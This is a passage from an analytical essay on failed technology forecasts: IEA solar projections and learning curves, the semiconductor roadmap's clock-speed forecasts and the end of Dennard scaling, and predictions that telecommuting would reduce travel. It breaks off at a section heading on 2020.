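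The models behind the reports of the UN's climate panel also consistently projected too little solar power. In *The Underestimated Potential of Solar Energy to Mitigate Climate Change*, Creutzig and colleagues (2017) concluded that modellers had missed how quickly costs would fall and how strongly governments would support solar in particular. Creutzig and colleagues thought solar could supply 30% to 50% of electricity in competitive markets if financing and the rest of the energy system kept pace. In 2025 it supplied just over 8%.

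### The loop between cost and deployment

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour and materials needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily as a factory built more of them. In its general form, Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. That share is the learning rate. If C is the cost and Q is cumulative production,

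C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)⁻ᵇ, and the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32. A tenfold increase in production is 3.3 doublings, so cost falls to 0.8³·³, or 48%, of its old level.

The 2018 projection implied that solar would become much cheaper while yearly sales stayed flat. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, which is 2.6 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the cost would fall by about 44%. Koomey made this objection, using solar's historical learning rate of 20% to 25%. He added that if policy alone had driven the earlier growth, keeping the policies should have kept the growth too.

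The agency had left out the feedback between cost and deployment, in which lower costs raise deployment and more deployment lowers costs. The strength of this feedback depends on how buyers respond to price. If each 1% fall in cost raises yearly sales by ε%, sales are proportional to Q raised to the power b × ε, where Q is the total installed. If ε is 0, sales stay flat, as in the agency's projection. If ε is 1, sales rise by a factor of about 1.8 while the total grows sixfold. Exponential growth requires b × ε to equal 1, which at a 20% learning rate means an ε of about 3.1. Between 2017 and 2025 the total grew about sevenfold and yearly additions about sixfold, which would imply an ε of 2.9 if cheaper panels were the only cause. Governments were also raising their targets, so the true response to price was probably weaker.

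The learning rate itself is also uncertain. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a review of thirteen studies of solar whose estimates range from 10% to 47%, with a mean of 23%. A tenfold increase in production would cut costs by 30% at the lowest rate and 88% at the highest. Gambhir and colleagues list many reasons for the spread, including that researchers often have to use prices because firms keep their costs secret, and that results depend on the years they choose.

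The most serious objection is that higher production may not be what lowers costs. Cheaper panels sell better, so production and cost would be linked even if production did nothing to reduce cost. Some researchers have found that the passage of time predicts costs about as well as production does. If time is the real cause, lower costs will still increase deployment, but extra deployment won't make costs fall faster.

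*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses US weapons production in the Second World War to separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of costs on demand. The government ordered weapons because it needed them, so demand did not depend on price. The paper attributes the fall in unit costs about equally to accumulated production and to a trend that would have happened anyway. If solar behaves like wartime factories, building more panels lowers costs and so increases demand, but this effect is weaker than the usual learning rates suggest.

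### Testing cost forecasts

In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) turned Wright's law into a probabilistic forecast. In their model, cost follows the learning curve with random shocks each year, so the forecast is a range that widens with time. They tested the method on more than fifty technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with recorded costs.

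"Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition" collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020, from the kind of model that the UN climate panel uses. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, which reduces them by 80% over a decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Solar costs also fell below some of the minimums that modellers had set.

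Their forecasts of solar's cost still depend on how much the world builds, and the researchers chose that amount for each of three scenarios. The fast scenario came out many trillions of dollars cheaper than continuing with fossil fuels, but the method does not predict whether the world will follow it.

In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared earlier surveys, in which experts had given probability ranges for future costs, with four statistical methods on six technologies whose 2019 costs were known. The statistical methods' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest this was likely because policies and markets across the energy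 sector had changed since the period from which the methods took their data.

Solar may also make the method look better than it is. Gambhir and colleagues point out that forecasters in the same decade overestimated how much the cost of nuclear power would fall and underestimated the fall for offshore wind.

### Fitting a growth curve

Another approach is to ignore cost and look only at how technologies spread. Most follow an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then more slowly as they near a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve, K / (1 + e⁻ʳ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁾), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint.

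Early data provide almost no information about an S-curve's ceiling. Well before the midpoint the curve is nearly exponential, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that the standard fitting techniques tend to put the ceiling too low, and can still do so when 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who used them in good faith would keep predicting that growth was about to level off.

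Wagenvoort and his co-workers then compiled 120 historical growth curves, some of them centuries old. They found that technologies take longer to approach the ceiling than to take off, so a lopsided curve fits better than the symmetrical logistic. Using that shape as a starting assumption, they forecast that solar will produce about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year by 2050. It produced 2.8 PWh in 2025, so the forecast requires growth of about 14% a year for twenty-five years.

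The 90% interval runs from 13 to 470 PWh. The bottom is less than five times current output and below the 27 PWh in the agency's 2022 net-zero scenario, while the top is many times all the useful energy the world consumes today. This range reflects the uncertainty but is hard to plan with. The same method is less optimistic about wind, with a median of 5 PWh that falls short of many climate scenarios. Wagenvoort kept only technologies whose curves were complete, which is questionable because it may leave out some that stalled halfway.

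### Scenarios and forecasts

In answer to its critics, the agency told the German broadcaster DW that the *Outlook* contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". It repeated the point in the 2025 edition (*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). In this report's terms, it claims to publish projections, which aren't wrong merely because governments later adopt different policies.

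This defence applies to the many errors that came from policy changes. It does not excuse outdated cost figures, because a projection based on current policies still has to start from current costs. It also does not excuse leaving out the feedback loop between panel prices and sales, because buyers would have responded to cheaper panels even if policies had not changed.

The agency also publishes shorter outlooks that it does call forecasts, and these were too low as well. Energi og Klima's *IEA renewables report* describes one in which the agency expected 405 GW of solar in 2020, with steady additions of about 40 GW a year. The world had about 760 GW. Evans records that in 2016 the agency forecast 134 GW of additions from all renewables together in 2017. Solar and onshore wind alone added 141 GW. Since the forecasts had the same fault, the fact that the scenarios aren't forecasts can't be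 the main explanation for their errors.

De Vos and de Jager (2014), in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*, accept that the *Outlook* isn't a prediction, but say that decision makers treat it as the world's most authoritative scenario exercise and that it aims to guide policy. TaiyangNews put "IEA Forecasts" in the headline of its report on the 2025 edition, above a number from a scenario that the agency says is not a forecast. Readers likewise treated the Census Bureau's preferred population series as a forecast. Pielke concludes in *Hits and Misses* that a scenario need not be a forecast, but must be plausible if policy is to be based on it.

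It is harder to establish whether the low projections did harm. Hans-Josef Fell, the president of the Energy Watch Group, who co-wrote its 2015 study, told DW that they were probably a major reason why the world neglected renewables for ten or twenty years. That is the opinion of a committed critic, and nobody knows what governments would have done with better projections. China, which mattered most, raised its solar target nearly sixtyfold while the *Outlook* was projecting flat markets. Countries and investors without their own analysts may have relied more on the *Outlook*.

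### What the extrapolators hold fixed

People who extrapolate solar's growth also make unstated assumptions, such as that governments will keep the market open. In late 2025 the agency cut its forecast of US solar growth to 2030 by almost 40% because tax credits were ending early and new rules restricted foreign suppliers (*Renewable electricity*). The United States added 43.1 GW of solar in 2025, 13.8% less than the year before, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

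China installed 368 GW of the 605 GW added in 2025, so the world curve largely reflects Chinese installations. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* reports that SolarPower Europe expects Chinese additions to fall 24% in 2026 after policy changes there, and world additions to fall 8% to 612 GW. That would be the first worldwide contraction in over twenty years. The 27% growth rate that predicted 2025 well gives 834 GW for 2026. That rate also reflected a particular period, and the agency's flat projection may finally be about right.

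Forecasters who extrapolate past growth also assume that grids can take the power. S&P Global, a market analysis firm, expects grid bottlenecks to become a central constraint, Kumar reports in *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026*. De l'Epine says new plants become less profitable when operators switch off panels because the grid can't use their output, a practice called curtailment. She thinks the world cannot install 1,000 GW of solar a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect it to reach that rate by 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW a year during the 2030s.

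The IEA still projects a nearly flat solar market. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the agency's November forecast of 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. If that covers six calendar years, it averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 figure. According to *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026), the main scenarios in the 2026 *Outlook* also changed little from the year before, although the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted energy supplies and many countries were turning to electricity for security.

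Much of the disagreement is about batteries, which can move midday power to the evening and so protect the value of additional panels. Forecasters now treat batteries as they used to treat solar, projecting that rapid growth will slow sharply. The world added about 110 GW of battery storage in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, after the market had grown by an average of 90% a year for five years. In the 2025 edition's current-policies scenario, the agency projects additions of around 135 GW a year by 2035.

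## Forecasts of processor speed

Unlike solar power, which kept growing after the International Energy Agency had projected that its growth would level off, processor speed stalled when chip makers had planned for many more years of growth. A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock, and its clock speed in gigahertz (GHz) is the number of steps it takes per second, in billions. Clock speeds doubled almost every two years in the 1990s, and in the early 2000s the industry expected them to pass 10 GHz by about 2010, but they stopped rising in 2004, just short of 4 GHz.

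### What chip makers expected

At a circuit design conference in February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger, Intel's head of architecture, forecast that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz, and perform over a trillion operations a second (Gelsinger 2001, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*). About two years later, Intel still expected to sell processors of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, according to a report on Design & Reuse, a website for chip designers.

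The industry's joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), made a similar forecast. Chip makers in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan published its tables, which reached fifteen years ahead, so that their suppliers would know what to have ready and when. The 2001 edition had over 800 contributors, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), a lecture by Kahng, who chaired the design group.

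The table compares clock speeds, in GHz, in three editions with those of Intel desktop processors on sale in the same years. The later editions' figures come from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2007).

| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | 4.2 | – | 3.8 (Pentium 4) |
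| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 (Core 2 Duo) |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 (Core i7) |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4.0 (Core i7) |

The 2001 edition's forecast was nearly right for 2004 but three and a half times too high for 2010 and seven times too high for 2016. The 2003 edition raised the figures just before the growth ended and forecast 53 GHz for 2018, its final year. Some chips ran faster than Intel's desktop models, but even the 5.2 GHz mainframe processor that IBM sold in 2010 ran at less than half the speed the 2001 edition forecast for that year. By 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

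Gelsinger had reason to forecast high speeds in 2001, because his earlier speed forecast had been far too low. In 1989 he and his colleagues had predicted that a processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at 250 megahertz, or 0.25 GHz. The Pentium 4 that Intel launched in late 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, six times the forecast speed. His 2001 forecast was again about right on transistors, but far too high on speed. Intel's six-core Core i7 of 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors, as he expected, but ran at 3.3 GHz, a sixth to a ninth of the speed he forecast.

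### Dennard's scaling rule

A transistor uses power each time it switches. This dynamic power is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor, in a paper that the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, the square of the voltage falls by a factor of about 2, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore halves. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so heat per area stays the same. If engineers reduce the dimensions but not the voltage, power per transistor doesn't change and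 heat per area doubles.

Chip makers never followed the rule exactly. According to the *System Drivers* chapter of the 2001 ITRS, they had historically lowered voltage to 0.85 of its old value with each generation, when the rule required 0.7. They had also multiplied clock speed by 2, when the rule allowed 1.4. The last column below uses these historical figures.

| Change per generation | Dennard's rule | Voltage held fixed | Industry's habit |
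|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | unchanged | × 0.72 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged | about unchanged |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per area | unchanged | × 2 | about × 2 |

Heat per area was roughly doubling with each generation while clock speeds were still rising. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports a thirtyfold increase even though voltage had roughly followed transistor size since the mid-1990s. Chip makers could tolerate this for a time because their processors had started out cool.

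One source of the gains in clock speed was also limited. Half of each doubling came from faster transistors. Designers got the other half by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer switches per tick of the clock. The 2001 roadmap measured a step at 32 switching delays in one generation and 26 in the next, and put the practical minimum at 14 to 16. Going from 26 to 16 makes a clock only 1.6 times as fast, which is about a generation and a half of the earlier gains from shorter steps. A forecaster could therefore have calculated how much speed shorter steps could still add.

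### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold, or the transistor switches slowly. Engineers who wanted to keep lowering the supply voltage therefore had to lower the threshold too.

But a transistor that is switched off still lets some current through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts multiplies leakage by a hundred. The relation depends on the chip's temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. Designers ended up balancing leakage against switching power. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Near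 that balance, lowering the voltage makes a chip either slower or leakier.

The roadmap's clock speeds depended on avoiding this problem. In the 2001 edition's device table, which Kahng reproduces, the supply voltage of fast processors falls from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. The threshold voltage falls from 0.19 volts to 0.003, and leakage rises a thousandfold. The 2007 edition doubled the 2016 supply voltage to 0.8 volts. Since power is proportional to the square of the voltage, this would produce four times the heat at the same clock speed and capacitance. In 2011, the National Research Council also attributed the worsening power problem to the difficulty of lowering voltages. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 1 volt.

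The assumption that voltage would keep falling was published, but in a table for device engineers, so anyone who looked only at the clock speeds would have missed it.

Meanwhile the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, had observed that it doubled at regular intervals, and the industry came to call this Moore's law, usually taking the interval to be two years. Between the Pentium 4 of 2000 and the six-core Core i7 of 2010, the count grew 28-fold, close to the 32-fold growth that five doublings would give, while clock speed only slightly more than doubled. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for so long that many people treated speed as part of Moore's law, but only the gains in speed depended on falling voltage.

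### Tejas and the move to several cores

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar chip for servers. InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* reported that both had a single core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and that Intel would move most of its processors to two cores by 2005. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that this brought the two-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, and linked the decision to power consumption and trouble making high-frequency chips.

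An Intel spokesman denied this, telling IT World Canada that the company had no engineering difficulties with Tejas and Jayhawk and had simply found that two cores made more business sense. The two explanations are similar, since two cores made more business sense largely because raising clock speed further produced so much more heat. The same article mentions reports that the chips used even more power than the Pentium 4 then on sale, which already ran hot.

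A 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 needed cooling for 84 watts, according to doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*. Intel's first dual-core desktop chip ran at the same speed and needed cooling for 95 watts. The Core 2 Duo, which had smaller transistors and a more efficient design, ran two cores at 3 GHz and needed cooling for 65 watts.

Two arguments favoured more cores over bigger ones. Fred Pollack of Intel had observed that a new processor design typically delivered about 1.4 times the performance of the old one while taking up twice the area. Two copies of the old design take up the same area and can do up to twice the work. The other argument came from the power formula. Two cores running at half the speed and half the voltage can do as much work as one at full speed, using 2 × (½)² × ½, or a quarter, of the power. But if the voltage cannot fall, two half-speed cores use as much dynamic power as one fast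 core, so the leakage problem limited this remedy too.

Extra cores also help only if programmers can divide the work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times as fast. Gelsinger thought several cores suited servers, which handle many separate requests at once.

Graphics is well suited to parallel processing because a chip can calculate thousands of pixels at the same time. In 2008 AMD sold a graphics chip that did 1.2 trillion calculations a second at only 0.75 GHz, by running 800 small arithmetic units together. Gelsinger's forecast of a trillion operations a second for 2010 therefore came true two years early, but on a different kind of chip running at about a thirtieth of the speed he had in mind. AI developers later used chips of this type to train their systems.

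### Who warned, and when

Dennard noted the leakage problem in his 1974 paper. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review, quotes his remark that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". In 1995 he and two colleagues judged that leakage would cause little trouble until 2004, the year Intel cancelled its Tejas processor.

Designers also had reason to expect a new technology to solve the power problem, because one had done so before. In the 1980s, processors using an older type of circuit, nMOS, reached over 10 watts. The industry switched to CMOS, the type it still uses, which cut power roughly tenfold. Clock speeds, which had stalled in the middle of that decade, began rising rapidly again. Jan Rabaey warned in both the 1995 and 2003 editions of his standard textbook that power was again becoming a dominant concern, and that this time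 no new technology seemed imminent.

By 2001 the warning was public. Gelsinger told the conference that power would become "prohibitively large for any practical application" if existing trends continued, citing papers that Intel colleagues had published in 1999. He recommended putting several processors on one chip. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that, if designers carried on as before, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. The next day the same outlet's *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001) made fun of him by imagining that he was overheating himself.

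In a talk, Bill Pohlman (2001) said that designers had treated power as a "given". His start-up sold equipment for delivering power to processors, so he had a commercial interest in the subject, but he described the industry's habit precisely.

Gelsinger explained in his paper why business as usual would fail, yet he closed with the prediction of 20 to 30 GHz. He may have hoped that new circuits would make such speeds possible. But he gave no calculation of how a 20 GHz chip would stay cool, and every remedy he proposed was a way to get more performance without a faster clock.

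### How the roadmaps responded

The 2001 *System Drivers* chapter admitted that earlier editions had rested on an "unstated assumption" that technology would advance in a straight line for every kind of product. It also predicted that clock speeds would stop doubling with each generation. Its reasons all concerned the length of the steps into which a processor divides its work, not power. Yet it calculated that processors built in the existing way would exceed their power limits more than twentyfold by 2016. It expected designers to double the number of cores on each chip with each generation. The same edition's clock-speed table still forecast a seventeenfold rise between 2001 and 2016.

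One defence of the forecasts is that the numbers were targets. Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" among the project's tensions. The tables marked in red any step with no known manufacturable solution, and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) warned that treating every number as certain "would be a serious mistake". However, the summary's foreword states that the document "predicts the main trends" of the industry, which weakens this defence.

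Readers took the numbers as predictions anyway, as they did with the Census Bureau's preferred series and the energy agency's scenarios. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, joins historical data for 1976 to 1999 to the industry's targets for 2001 to 2016. According to the chart's notes, the points for those later years came from the roadmap's 2002 update.

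In 2007, three years after Intel cancelled its Tejas processor, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors cut its forecast for the long-run growth of clock speeds from about 17% a year to 8%, to keep chips below 200 watts. Even 8% was too high, and later editions reduced it to 4%.

One earlier calculation had come closer. Kahng's slides include a scenario labelled "w/o innovation", from the 2000 update of the roadmap, in which clock speeds double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 0.6 GHz in 1999, it gives 1.7 GHz in 2005 and 3.4 GHz in 2011. The 2011 figure is about what desktop processors ran at, but this is a coincidence, because real chips had passed 3 GHz years earlier and then stayed near that speed instead of climbing slowly until 2011.

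### Forecasts that Moore's law was about to end

The same industry was too pessimistic about shrinking transistors. The 1999 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a point where so many of the necessary steps were marked red, meaning they had no known solution, that shrinking might stop by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003, but shrinking continued past both dates. The roadmaps also underestimated the pace of shrinking. The 1994 edition expected each generation to take three years, and chip makers did it in two. Kahng's 2002 summary again expected a three-year pace for memory chips, then added "so we have said before".

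Gordon Moore himself also expected an early end to the law. According to Intel's transcript of a 2007 company event, Gelsinger reminded Moore that he had predicted the law's death many years before and told him, "We didn't listen to you."

These forecasts usually started from a real obstacle and assumed that nobody would find a way around it. One such obstacle was the wavelength of light. Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and light cannot easily print features much smaller than its wavelength. In the mid-1980s they used a wavelength of 365 nanometres. They later moved to 193 nanometres, filled the gap between lens and chip with water to sharpen the image, redesigned the masks, and eventually switched to extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres.

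Another problem was the insulating layer under a transistor's gate, which leaked badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 Intel launched chips with a hafnium-based insulator that worked as well in a thicker layer. Engineers had seen the problem coming long before and had begun looking for a replacement in the mid-1990s, but finding the right material took years of trial and error.

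*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this "history of false alarms" should make people cautious about the next alarm. That is sensible, but somebody who applied it in 2001 would also have dismissed Gelsinger's correct warning about power. A manufacturer can get around some obstacles by changing the light source or the insulator, but leakage depends on temperature, and nobody was going to sell desktop computers that had to run far below freezing. That difference was visible at the time, since Dennard had described it in 1974. It was a reason to expect voltage to stop falling, though it could not rule out a new kind of switch like the one that had rescued the industry in the 1980s.

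### Chip scaling in 2026

Manufacturers are still making transistors smaller, but more slowly than before. The Shape of Code dates the slowdown to about 2014 and says that the names of chip generations, such as "3 nanometres", have since become marketing labels with no connection to the size of anything on the chip. Some say Moore's law died in 2010, while Intel still promotes it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* reports that the three leading manufacturers, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, all plan generations with names between 1 and 2 nanometres. An engineer it quotes expects shrinking to reach a limit eventually.

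How fast processors have improved depends partly on the measure. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 1,900 times as many as the Pentium 4 of 2000, which is close to a doubling every two years. But the H100 is almost four times as large, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every two and a half years. Its clock runs at under 2 GHz, not much faster than the Pentium 4's.

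## Forecasts that telecommunications would replace travel

From the early 1970s, when few people had seen a computer, forecasters expected that office workers would one day do their jobs at any desk with a connection. Many also predicted that people would travel less, and the roads would clear, once they could work, shop and meet by wire. Cheaper processors eventually let millions of office workers work this way, but home working spread slowly, and Americans drove more almost every year.

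### Moving the work to the worker

The 1973 oil embargo gave the idea its first serious backing. According to Graham and Marvin's *Telecom—transport trade offs*, the US government commissioned the early research in response to the energy crisis. Much of it simply compared the energy used by a telephone call with that used by a journey by car, train or aeroplane. The call used so much less that researchers became excited about replacing journeys with calls.

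Jack Nilles, who studied whether telecommunications could replace travel at the University of Southern California, coined the word "telecommuting". *Telecommunications-Transportation Tradeoffs* (Nilles, Carlson and colleagues, 1974) reported on the research, and a book, *The Telecommunications-transportation tradeoff* (Nilles, 1976), followed. In *Telecommuting*, Nilles, Carlson and colleagues (1976) wanted to relieve the peak loads that commuters put on large American cities twice a day.

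Nilles and his team also tested telecommuting with an insurance company. He recalls in *The Original Report* that they began with a long list of possible problems, starting with a collapse in productivity, and that none of them happened. The company's president still dropped the scheme when the research ended, because it was too radical. Thirty years later the company was offering telecommuting to its employees again.

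*Talk is cheaper*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, put commuting by car at more than 40% of urban mileage but only about 4% of American energy use. It described telecommuting as best suited to industries that mainly handle information. If half of all car commuters worked in such jobs and stayed at home one day in five, urban mileage would fall by about 4% (40% × ½ × ⅕) and national energy use by about 0.4%. If they stayed at home all week, national energy use would fall by about 2%. Telecommuting could therefore never have done much about the energy crisis that prompted its funding, though it might have helped with rush hour.

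The futurist Alvin Toffler made much larger claims in *The Third Wave* (1980). He described the "electronic cottage", a home where people would work at a computer terminal instead of going to an office. He wrote that if as little as 10% to 20% of the workforce started working from home over the next twenty or thirty years, the economy, the cities and the family would change almost beyond recognition.

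The subject had reached official transport policy by the time the U.S. Department of Transportation published *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993). The report included a chart adapted from a paper by Nilles. The department credited the paper only later, in a correction. Officials and advocates used some of the same material, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

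### The same activities by other means

In their book, Nilles and his co-authors complained that until the early 1970s the American economy had run as if dependence on the car would grow indefinitely (quoted in Government Executive, 2015). But the case for replacing travel also assumed that people would go on doing the same things in the same places and that only the means would change.

Travel is roughly a product of three things:

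T = N × s × d

Telecommunications lowers the share of activities away from home, such as a day's work or a meeting, that people travel to. A forecast that considers only this effect assumes that the number of activities and the average travel distance stay the same.

A woman who lives 10 miles from her office and commutes by car five days a week drives 100 miles. If she works at home on Fridays, she drives 80. But if commuting less often leads her to buy a bigger house 12.5 miles from the office, her four return trips total 100 miles again, not counting any driving she does on Fridays.

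*ICT Innovation and Sustainability of the Transport Sector* (Black and van Geenhuizen, 2006) lists both longer commutes and new trips on days at home among the ways information technology changes travel. It adds that online booking made flights and hotels cheaper, so people took more trips. *Transport's digital age transition* (Lyons, 2014), which builds on work that Ilan Salomon and Patricia Mokhtarian began in the 1980s, lists seven ways the technology affects travel. In only one does a call or a message simply replace a trip. In another, people make contacts through teleconferences and then want to meet them in person. Technology can also make a train journey more useful and therefore easier to put up with.

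Rossel (2003), in *Exploring the rebound-effect of information technologies on mobility systems*, argues that traffic management systems that improve the flow on a road also make room for more traffic. The same would apply to telecommuting, since commuters who stay at home free up rush-hour road space for other drivers.

Many studies could not have detected new trips generated by telecommunications. *Perspectives on Telecommunications and Transportation* describes the usual method, which begins with a limited set of uses that do cut travel, such as telecommuting, and then measures or assumes how much travel one substitution saves. Researchers who use this method count the trips that disappear but don't look for new ones.

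Technologies unrelated to communication can also change where people go. Hubers and Lyons, in *Assessing future travel demand*, give the example of the home freezer. It let families shop weekly instead of daily, which helped large out-of-town supermarkets prosper and helped put neighbourhood shops out of business. As a result, people came to need a car to buy food, an effect that researchers studying only telephones and traffic would probably have missed.

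The assumption that people's activities would stay constant had some support. Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, compare time-use diaries from four developed countries between the 1970s and the new millennium. The share of a weekday spent on paid work, socialising, television and reading barely changed, even as the internet and mobile phones spread. But a diary that records eight hours of work does not record how far away the office was, and traffic depends on that distance.

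In *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer* (1997), written for the Dutch transport ministry, Frank Geels and Wim Smit collected past predictions about information technology and traffic and compared them with what happened. In a later article, *Failed technology futures* (2000), they argue that sweeping early promises normally give way to more sober assessments, because expectations help a technology to develop. An early promise is therefore partly a bid for support and a poor guide to the outcome.

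Anderson and Stoneman draw three main causes of failure from this work and a similar study. The first is the belief that technology determines what people do. Their counterexample is the telephone, which people used for conversation although its inventors did not intend that. The second is a poor understanding of social trends. Hubers and Lyons note that the contraceptive pill helped more women into paid work, and that working mothers tend to commute by car because they combine the journey with errands. The third is the belief that change moves in a straight line, which the insurance company's thirty-year detour contradicts.

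### How much travel telecommuting removed

Mokhtarian estimated in 1998 how much travel telecommuting saved, and Rossel reproduces her figures. About 6.1% of the workforce may have been telecommuting, at least in California, for an average of 1.2 days a week. On any given workday, that kept about 1.5% of the workforce at home (6.1% × 1.2/5) and removed at most 1.1% of household vehicle travel. After she allowed for the new travel that telecommuting might cause, the saving fell to at most 0.6%.

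A later nationwide study by Choo and colleagues, which Black and van Geenhuizen cite, estimated that telecommuting cut American vehicle miles by 0.8% or less. This is compatible with the clear savings found in small trials. Telecommuters in a trial did drive less that week, but there were few telecommuters nationwide, most stayed at home only a day or so a week, and some of the offsetting changes, such as moving house, take years.

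The evidence for substitution is weaker for telecommunications as a whole. Lyons quotes Mokhtarian's 2003 judgement that evidence of a net reduction in travel was "virtually non-existent", while evidence that telecommunications and travel grow together was substantial but not definitive. Causation is hard to establish. Black and van Geenhuizen point out that early online shoppers included busy people who already made more trips, so a survey could easily link online shopping to more travel when being busy explains both. *If telecommunication is such a good substitute for travel* lists twelve reasons why travel and congestion keep growing and four for expecting some substitution.

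### Home working and driving since 1970

The Census Bureau counts Americans who usually work at home, and the Federal Highway Administration estimates how far all the country's vehicles travel.

| Year | Workers usually at home | Distance driven (trillion miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.5% | 1.1 |
| 1980 | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| 1990 | 3.0% | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 3.3% | 2.7 |
| 2010 | 4.3% | 3.0 |
| 2019 | 5.7% | 3.3 |
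| 2021 | 17.9% | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 13.3% | 3.3 |

Toffler wrote when the share of workers who worked at home was at its lowest. It had fallen from 7.2% in 1960 as farmers and other people who worked where they lived gave up or took jobs elsewhere. By 2010, the end of his thirty-year forecast, the share was less than half the lower figure in that forecast.

The driving column shows how little telecommuting could have affected total traffic in this period. A 0.8% saving in 2000 would have been about 22 billion miles, and during the 1990s Americans' annual driving grew by that much every four or five months. A forecaster who predicted the substitution exactly but ignored growth in population, incomes and car ownership would still have greatly underestimated traffic.

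Any forecast of "the share working from home" also depends on the definition. Lyons reproduces British survey figures for 2010 showing that 2.9% of the workforce worked mainly in their own home, 8.4% worked in various places with home as a base, and 15.3% worked at or from home at least one full day a week. A forecast of 10% would have been far too high by the first definition and too low by the third. All three shares had grown since 1997, but the first had risen only from 2.4%.

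Car use per head eventually levelled off or fell in several rich countries in the early 2000s, before the financial crisis. Over about ten years, mileage per resident fell 20% in London and rose 6% in rural areas, and fewer young people were getting driving licences. Lyons suspects that digital technology contributed, but he concludes that the evidence neither supports nor refutes this. In 2013, Britain's transport department still forecast that road traffic would grow 43% by 2040.

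### The shock of 2020

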